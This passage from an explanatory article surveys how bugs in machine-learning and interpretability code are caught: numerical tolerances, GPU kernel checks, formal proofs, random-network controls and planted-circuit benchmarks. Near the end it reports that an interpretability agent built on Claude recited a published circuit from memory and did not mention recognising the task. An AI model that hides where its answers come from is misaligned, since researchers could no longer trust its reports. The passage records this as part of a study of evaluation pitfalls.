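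Two correct programs rarely give exactly the same answer, because computers round every result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. A correct program that starts with 1000 + 4 rounds 1004 to 1000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1000. Another correct program that starts with 4 + 4 gets 8, adds 1000, and rounds 1008 to 1010.

Testers therefore accept differences below some tolerance. Correct code can fail if the tolerance is too tight, and bugs can pass if it is too loose. Zhan and colleagues' tool first picks out values that may match, using a default tolerance of 0.01, and then tests the match in other ways. At that tolerance, more than half of the faulty activations from OpenAI's GELU error in GPT-2 small would have passed as correct. But at least a tenth of them were off by more than 0.01, so a test that required every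 activation to match would still have failed.

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) examined 82 bugs in GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics processors. Developers usually test a kernel by comparing it with a trusted version on random inputs. Vu and Tan estimate that this test would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs, even if it could try every input.

Six of the bugs produced errors smaller than the tolerance. One kernel added a small constant when it should have subtracted it to recover a variance. If the constant is 0.00001, the result is too high by 0.00002, and a test with a tolerance of 0.0001 passes. Other kernels wrote the correct output and then kept writing into memory that the test didn't check. Another added its result to the value already in memory, which is often zero during testing.

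*TTrace* uses a theoretical analysis of rounding errors to decide how large a difference to accept at each point. This helped it detect 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a system for training models on many processors. A simpler option, if the code allows it, is to run both versions with 64-bit numbers. This shrinks rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million, while the error from adding a constant instead of subtracting it stays the same size.

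### Shape checkers

Some tools check tensor shapes before the program runs. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) points out that without such a check, a mismatch might stop a program only after hours of computation. In the languages it discusses, a matrix's type includes how many rows and columns it has, so the compiler can reject a multiplication of matrices with incompatible dimensions.

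This also helps with silent bugs if the tool makes programmers ask for broadcasting explicitly, as the system described in *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does. That system would have rejected the subtraction that turned four house-price errors into 16, unless the programmer had asked for a 4 × 4 result. But a tool that checks only sizes can't tell a 12 × 12 table of layers and heads from the same table with its rows and columns swapped. A tool that also names each dimension can catch the swap if the programmer has used the right names.

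### Proving that code is correct

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries, while formal verification proves a statement about every possible input. The programmer writes a theorem that specifies what the code should compute, then proves it in a language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step.

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) proved that when Certigrad, a small machine learning system, estimates gradients from random samples, the estimates are correct on average. One of their examples shows how attempting a proof can expose a bug. The function log(1 + eˣ) has the derivative eˣ / (1 + eˣ), but the draft code returns 1 / (1 + eˣ). The proof gets stuck because it would have to show that these two expressions are equal, and the programmer can read the correct formula from the failed step.

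In Certigrad, the proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores results for reuse. The system took only 7% longer than TensorFlow for each pass through the training data. But the proof assumed exact real numbers, while the running program rounded them. It also assumed that Eigen, the unverified library for matrix arithmetic, was correct.

A false assumption can make a proof worthless. Selsam and colleagues give the example of assuming that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0, which would let someone prove that 0 = 1, and then anything else.

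By 2026, such proofs covered much more of machine learning. TorchLean includes a mathematical definition of attention and an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. George and colleagues proved that TorchLean's method for computing gradients is correct for any network built from operations with correct derivative rules. The proof does not cover its GPU code. Exact arithmetic is also slow, and one stage of an experiment took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. Shahin's tool returns a derivative, a proof that it is correct, and the inputs for which the proof holds. It succeeded on all 500 test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, but it handles only functions of one variable.

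*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Volta, which can prove that two GPU kernels compute the same function, including kernels for matrix multiplication and attention. Vu and Tan's tool, RACER, takes a similar approach. It runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula, and then checks whether the formulas are equal. For example, it can recognise that (x + y)² and x² + 2xy + y² are the same. The formulas are exact, so the comparison needs no tolerance.

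Vu and Tan ran RACER on 2,408 kernels. It proved 1,698 of them equivalent to a reference in at least one setup and found no sign of a bug in any other setup. It could not run another 499 kernels. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Volta detected only 9 of the 82. Each proof applies only to the tensor shapes and settings that RACER checked.

AI agents may reduce the work that such proofs require. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes three versions of a kernel that combines several steps of an MLP block, all written with an agent's help, and establishes that all three match PyTorch. Two of them gave bit-for-bit identical results, so only one of that pair needed a proof. Specification and proof took about an hour for each of the two versions that needed them.

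These proofs cover the arithmetic that interpretability scripts rely on, but the scripts can still have the wrong layer number or label. Researchers could at least prove that a script's central formula matches the equation in their paper, a check that ROME's code would have failed.

### When both versions are wrong

A differential test can miss a mistake that both implementations share. Xie and colleagues warn that different groups of programmers may make the same types of mistakes, citing a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Vu and Tan found that some faulty kernels had existing tests with the same faulty logic.

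Suppose two researchers write separate patching scripts and both believe that the software library counts layers from one, when it counts from zero. Their scripts will agree on every number and pass all three patching tests, but both will attribute the results to the wrong layers. They would be more likely to notice the error if one of them looked up a layer by its name in the model rather than by its number.

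Two teams can also share a mistake because it is in the paper they both followed. Anthropic's earlier instructions for an SAE's starting weights made them far too small, so two teams that followed the instructions would have written matching code with the same error. A formal proof that their code followed the instructions would have succeeded despite the error.

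## Random networks, shuffled labels and simple baselines

A negative control can sometimes expose a mistake that two implementations share. The researcher runs the whole procedure, from data to final score, on a case where a sound method should find nothing. If the procedure still finds something, the original result may have the same cause.

The most famous negative control is a dead salmon. In 2009, neuroscientists put it in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, as Méloux and colleagues recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan has 10,000 spots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem active by chance.

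### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the idea by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the saliency map each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map of a bird photo should differ from the trained network's.

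The simplest kind of map shows the gradient, which is how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produces cleaner maps, but they stayed the same however many layers were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

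In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned no connection between the digit's shape and its label.

The test result can depend on how the researcher compares the maps. With the integrated gradients method, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and a correlation that ignored plus and minus signs stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately, because pixels that had counted towards "bird" were now as likely to count against it.

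Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sound method can fail the test comparing its maps for trained and random networks because of the task. The standard images of handwritten digits contain only the digit, so a correct map highlights it whether the network is trained or random. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. It passed, as did the plain gradient, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

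Useless methods can also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the usual score for the similarity of two maps, which includes this factor:

(2 × covariance + c) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + c)

Here c is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and c is 0.01. Two identical maps have a covariance of 1 and score 2.01 / 2.01 = 1. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of 0 and score 0.01 / 2.01, or about 0.005. Lower similarity counts as better in this test, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get a nearly perfect result.

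Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers barely respond to grass, the grass can't matter much to the output, whatever the weights above them, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. This explains why some maps change little when the lower layers still have their trained weights. It doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when every layer was random, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection might.

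### Control tasks for probes

A probe needs a different control because it is trained too. Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can recognise "dog" in the activations can memorise the label "noun" for it, even if the network does not represent grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows three probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

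| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorising. The control also changes a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognise, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

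High accuracy on a control task doesn't always come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. To give "dog" its random tag, a probe must first identify "dog" from the activations, so the control task partly measures how clearly the network represents each word.

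A control works best when it targets a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The paper scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position can't explain the whole result.

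### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on versions of the same models with random weights. For a stricter control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so the model received no information about which tokens were in the text.

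They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. As in OpenAI's work on GPT-2 neurons, another language model wrote an explanation of each one. It then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were ones that activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the scores for random weights were noticeably worse.

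Random networks don't destroy the structure of the text. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces:

W x = W (D z) = (W D) z

Only the features' directions have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, a small random MLP made some inputs look even sparser.

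Other interpretability researchers replied that the automatic scoring explains part of the effect. A latent that activates only on the word "file" is easy to describe and predict, and SAEs trained on random networks find many such latents. Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that activates on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as it should if latents there represent more abstract things, but stayed lower in the random models.

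Entropy can't replace the explanation score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Its latents activated on many different tokens, but nobody could explain them. A researcher needs latents that are both explainable and not tied to one token. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average explanation score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained networks. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

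It makes no sense to measure how much a random model's loss rises when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, because the model already performs no better than chance.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent activates, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a less strict version, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

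The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. "One-latent probing" is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the most useful latent for a concept, such as a text's sentiment. "Editing" tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

| SAE | Variance explained | One-latent probing | Editing |
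|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic explanations scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed close to random. However, no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on picking the best baseline for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 of their comparisons, at one-latent probing in 21 of 30, and at editing in 20 of 30.

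The softer baseline is also less random than it sounds. Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start lets a latent's direction combine 0.8 parts of that start with 0.6 parts of a new direction, so its similarity with the new direction can be about 0.6. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 parts of a new direction, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

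The small gaps are still a problem for using these scores as evidence that an SAE has found a model's real features. Among 73,728 latents, one will probably track sentiment fairly well by luck, much as some spots in the salmon's brain tracked the photographs. The editing score has a different weakness. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. On layer 19 of the same model, every SAE in the comparison, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

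### Causal abstraction in random networks

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the algorithm might first work out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then use the order to choose a name. The researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new numbers, a few of which should stand for the name order. The researcher then swaps those few numbers between two sentences, translates the results back into activations and lets the network finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap.

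In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a neural network as the alignment map and scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. On a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, a small random network scored over 80%.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map matches one to the other. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can be set to values that lead to each possible answer. The activations then contain everything about the input, so a powerful enough map can in effect run the algorithm itself. It can identify the sentence, work out what the algorithm would do, and write activations that make the network give that answer.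 The proof also assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments show that high scores are possible even when it doesn't.

Simple maps did much better on this control. When the map could only rotate or reflect the activations, it came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model learned the task. Restricting the map therefore removes the false finding, but a restricted map would also miss an algorithm whose variables the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how powerful the map should be. Researchers who use probes face the same choice, as Hewitt and Liang's large MLP shows.

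### A significance test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues give their own dead salmon example. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations. Several of the main directions of variation were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance on held-out sentences. Some of the correlations could be luck, since the researchers tested many directions. The probe probably succeeded because a random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which is which.

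Comparing a probe with guessing is therefore the wrong comparison. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing it with the same probe on many random networks. The researcher randomises the network n times, runs the full method on each copy, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the trained network were no different from 19 random ones, each of the 20 would be equally likely to come first, so the trained network would beat all the others by luck 1 time in 20. The formula gives the same value, (1 + 0) / (19 + 1) = 0.05. If one random network does at least as well as the trained one, p rises to 0.10. With nine random networks, p can't fall below 0.10 however good the result is.

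They tried the test on probes of BERT, using 20 random copies. For sentiment, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random copies, though the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies, and by much smaller margins than over guessing.

A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are on a map. The random copies kept the trained model's starting vectors for each token, which already contain some geography. The trained model's final layers still did significantly better than the random ones. Copies with random starting vectors would have been easier to beat, but the trained model's advantage could then have come entirely from its starting vectors, so the result would have shown nothing about the layers.

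The sentiment result does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. With 20 random copies, a layer has to beat every one of them to reach p = 0.05, since a single match gives 2/21, or about 0.095. With 99 copies, up to four could match it. Testing many layers has the opposite problem of producing false positives. If a model has 12 layers with nothing to find, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, if the layers were independent. They aren't, so the real figure is lower, but a researcher who reports only the best layer still makes the mistake described in the salmon example.

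### Finding out why a control failed

A failed control can mean that the code has a bug, the metric is invalid, or the data contains real structure that the researcher forgot about. Suppose a sentiment probe gets 65% on a random network when the researcher expected 50%. Four quick checks can help distinguish these causes.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the random network's activations with the trained network's | They are identical | Bug: the script is still using the trained network |
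| Give every text the most common label | 65% | Metric: accuracy rewards ignoring the text |
| Shuffle the labels and retrain the probe | Still 65%, although the most common label gives only 50% | Bug: the script may be training on its test examples |
| Train the probe on word counts, without any network | 65% | Structure in the data |

The first bug is easy to make when a script saves activations to disk to avoid recomputing them. The script may load the trained network's activations when it should be testing a random network. The control then gives exactly the same score as the real experiment, and the researcher may throw away a good result.

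Shuffling labels is the best check on the code, because nothing in a text can predict a label assigned at random. But the check misses reviews that appear in both the training and test data, since each copy gets its own shuffled label and the duplicates no longer help the probe.

When the data explains a random network's score, the code may be correct and the metric may be measuring what it should. A probe that scores 65% on a random network is correctly detecting clues about sentiment in the activations, but its score doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment. The researcher can keep the probe and report how much higher it scores on the trained network than on the random one.

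Random weights don't suit every experiment. The invented script that reported 60% for one attention head divides by the model's preference for "Mary", which might be only 0.02 points in a random network. If disabling the head changed that preference to 0.05, the script would report (0.02 − 0.05) / 0.02, or −150%, which is meaningless. A better control is to keep the trained network and disable other heads chosen at random. If they typically score 55%, a score of 60% is not unusual.

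### What a pass rules out

Méloux and colleagues call avoiding dead-salmon results "a very low bar". A result that passes a control depends on something the control removed, such as the trained weights or the real labels, but the researcher may still have described that dependence incorrectly.

Many bugs also survive negative controls. If the attention-head script disables a head in the wrong layer, it can still pass, because that head may matter far more than a random one. A script whose patches never reach the model reports no effect for any network, trained or random, so it passes every negative control. To catch this bug, the researcher needs a case where patching should have an effect.

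## Models and tasks whose answers are known in advance

A positive control is a case in which a sound method should find a known answer. Suppose a researcher runs the attention-head script on a small network in which head 3 of layer 2 is solely responsible for choosing "Mary". If the script never changes the model, it reports 0% for every head. If it starts counting layers from the wrong number, it attributes the choice to a head in layer 1 or layer 3. A negative control could miss either bug, but here the researcher can see that the answer is wrong.

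Ordinary training doesn't supply such networks, so researchers have to build them, or find a task where the answer comes from somewhere else.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a readable program directly into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformers can do. One example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

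1. It turns the program into a graph of operations. Here the first operation marks each token as x or not x, and the second averages the marks over the tokens so far.
2. It lists every value that each operation can produce. For inputs of up to three tokens, the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation into a piece of a transformer. The marking step works on one token at a time, so it becomes an MLP block. The averaging step combines tokens, so it becomes an attention head that spreads its attention equally over the tokens so far.
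4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that the marks exist before the head averages them.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, where nothing else may write.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The finished model has two attention blocks and two MLP blocks, but the first attention block and the last MLP block do nothing. A method that searches for the circuit should therefore return one MLP block and one attention head. A probe for the marks would succeed even before the MLP block has computed them, because the input already shows which tokens are x. With a compiled model, the researcher can see that the probe's success is not evidence of where the computation happens.

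Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled models more natural by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for each position. A researcher who checked findings about the compressed model against the original program could have marked a correct finding as wrong.

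### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and its variables don't share space the way features in trained networks often do. In *InterpBench*, Gupta (not the Gupta who studied ROME), Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that such unrealistic networks are a poor basis for judging interpretability methods. They instead trained 86 small transformers to follow circuits fixed in advance. 85 of the circuits came from Tracr programs, and the other was a simplified version of the published circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John.

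They built on interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of a program to a part of the network. Training replaces a part's activation with the one from a run on another input, makes the same swap in the program, and penalises the network if the two outputs differ.

This still lets parts of the network outside the circuit affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network's output is the sum of three parts, only one of which belongs to the circuit. That part could compute 3x + 2 while the two spare parts compute x and −x, which cancel out. The output is then always right, and every swap in the circuit's part gives the right result. For x = 1 the network correctly returns 5, but if the researcher replaces the first spare part's activation with its value for x = 5, the network returns 9. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues prevented this by also swapping activations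 in the spare parts during training and penalising any change in the output.

After this training, replacing a spare part's activation with its average didn't change the output, but setting it to zero sometimes did. This may mean the planted circuits are not exactly right. The change may also be harmless, because the training lets a spare part contribute a constant, and zeroing removes that constant, as it did with Yavuz's neurons.

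The team then tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the models. ACDC tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Subnetwork probing, run in two versions, learns which parts it can switch off. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to simultaneously estimate the effect of patching each connection, and a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the original and patched activations. ACDC clearly beat the standard version of subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison on fewer tasks had rated the two about equal. Plain EAP did poorly, while the difference between EAP-IG and ACDC was not statistically significant.

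The artificial networks may have influenced this ranking. Their gradients were very small, possibly because the team had trained them until they followed the circuit perfectly. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have in an ordinary model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares circuit-finding methods on one model with a known circuit and on four ordinary language models. Each method scores every connection. For the known circuit, the benchmark reports the AUROC, which measures how well these scores separate the circuit's connections from the rest. Random guessing gives 0.5.

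The ordinary models have no known circuit, so the benchmark relies on faithfulness. It keeps the top 0.1% of connections, then the top 0.2%, and so on, ablates the rest each time and calculates:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each term measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. The benchmark averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is the best result. The table shows both measures for sentences like the one about Mary and John.

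| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, activations from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

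Exact patching measures what the EAP methods only estimate. It came first on GPT-2 small but scored 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together. But noise from having few examples would push the score towards 0.5, and a score of 0.28 means that the method tended to rank the circuit's connections below the others. A sign error in the code would have this effect. So would correct code that ranks connections by signed effect, if many of the circuit's connections work against the right answer. The result may also be partly due to chance, because it comes from a single small model. Since the circuit is known, a researcher could check which of its connections got the lowest scores.

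EAP with average activations also ranked differently on the two measures. It came second on the known circuit but did far worse than the other EAP methods on GPT-2 small. One reason may be that the benchmark replaces ablated parts with activations from another prompt, which favours methods that do the same when scoring connections.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that two approaches did especially well. One averaged the scores from several methods, and the other rescored the connections on resampled data and dropped those whose effect kept changing sign. Neither was best in every case, and on one task the second approach did worse than plain EAP, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09. The published results don't score any of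 the new methods on the known circuit, so the only evidence for their improvements is faithfulness.

The benchmark also tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a method has found the right place, copying the activations there from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The best method trains a rotation of the activations, like the simplest alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues tested. In Llama-3.1, it appeared to work on prompts where the carry and the tens digit of the answer always changed together, but it failed on randomly chosen prompts, so it had probably found the tens digit rather than the carry.

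Nobody knows whether these models store a carried 1, so the method may have failed because there was none to find. Testing it on a network trained to carry would settle that. Such a network would also help with the opposite problem, in which a method appears to find a variable that the model doesn't store. In the competition, more flexible maps raised the average success rate for locating a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%, but Arad and colleagues warn that such a map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

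### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

To test SAEs, researchers can skip the network and generate activations from features they have chosen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum:

activation = fixed vector + sum of (strength × direction) over the active features

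About 34 features are active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general feature is active, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". An SAE trained on this data should have latents that point in the planted directions and activate when the planted features do.

None of the five SAE types tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations from only the first part of their list of latents, had the best latents but poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, improved reconstruction without learning the planted features. There were too many planted features for their directions to all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploited the overlaps.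 On a real model, where nobody knows the features, a researcher who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong type.

The test takes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE on one high-end graphics processor, so a researcher can run a new training script on it before using a real model. If a standard type of SAE recovers far fewer features than in the published results, the script probably has a bug. The test could expose even a bug that lowers the training loss, as the ghost grads bug did. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes using the same planted features to check the scores researchers give SAEs on real models. Researchers train SAEs on the artificial data and see whether those with higher scores also recovered the features better.

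### Planted bugs in image classifiers

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and see whether an interpretability method reveals it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tests saliency maps this way, using four kinds of bug.

| Bug | How they planted it | Did the maps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Mostly: the maps highlighted the background |
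| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the "bird" and "dog" labels in training | No: an image's map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong |
| Reset weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down | Not with guided backpropagation and similar methods, which ignored the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other images | Often not by eye, though the ranking of pixels changed |

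For the last bug, the plain gradient's maps from a model trained on clothes and one trained on handwritten digits had a visual similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was 0.001. A researcher who only looked at the maps could have missed this mismatch, which is easy to detect by calculating the correlation.

The background result is less convincing than it seems. Adebayo and colleagues report similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 between the maps and a reference answer, but they made that reference partly from each method's own map of the background without an animal. They also used a simpler reference, which gave all the importance to the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it. VarGrad, which scored 0.98 against the first reference, scored only 0.075 against the second. Even with a planted bug, the researcher has to decide what a correct map should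 look like.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was to sell. For a sound model, the median ratings for three types of map were 4, 4 and 3. A model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but the testers rejected it mainly because its predictions were wrong. A model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. Most testers said that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it, so a method can reveal a bug without leading people to act on it.

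### Published findings as answer keys

An easier positive control is to run new code on a network that someone has already studied and compare the results. The reference answer is then another group's interpretation, which may be wrong.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the parts of a known circuit and describes what each part does. GPT-5 judged which of the experts' published descriptions each of the agent's descriptions matched. The agent seemed competitive with the experts on six circuits, so the researchers looked more closely at the disagreements.

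Experts had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 examples of general text, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label has some basis, since 42% is far above chance when a head can attend to many tokens, and the experts had studied the head on sentences like the one about Mary and John. But a researcher who expected the label to hold everywhere might change correct code to try to get the expected result. Haklay and colleagues found that several heads in LLaMA-7B also did not consistently behave as labelled.

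The experts' groupings still reflect real similarities between heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues used such swaps to score how alike the heads in each group were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

A published answer is also a poor test for a system that has already seen it. When the researchers asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. During its analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. To find out whether Claude used the experimental results, the researchers mixed them with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once the scrambled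 share passed 70%, so memory alone can't explain its accuracy.

Human researchers who know the published circuit may likewise debug only until their code reproduces it, even if two bugs now cancel out.

### Practical tasks

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a practical task whose right answers come from outside interpretability. For example, if a method is supposed to find where a model represents harmful intent, they can use it to flag harmful requests in a set that people have labelled, then count the mistakes.

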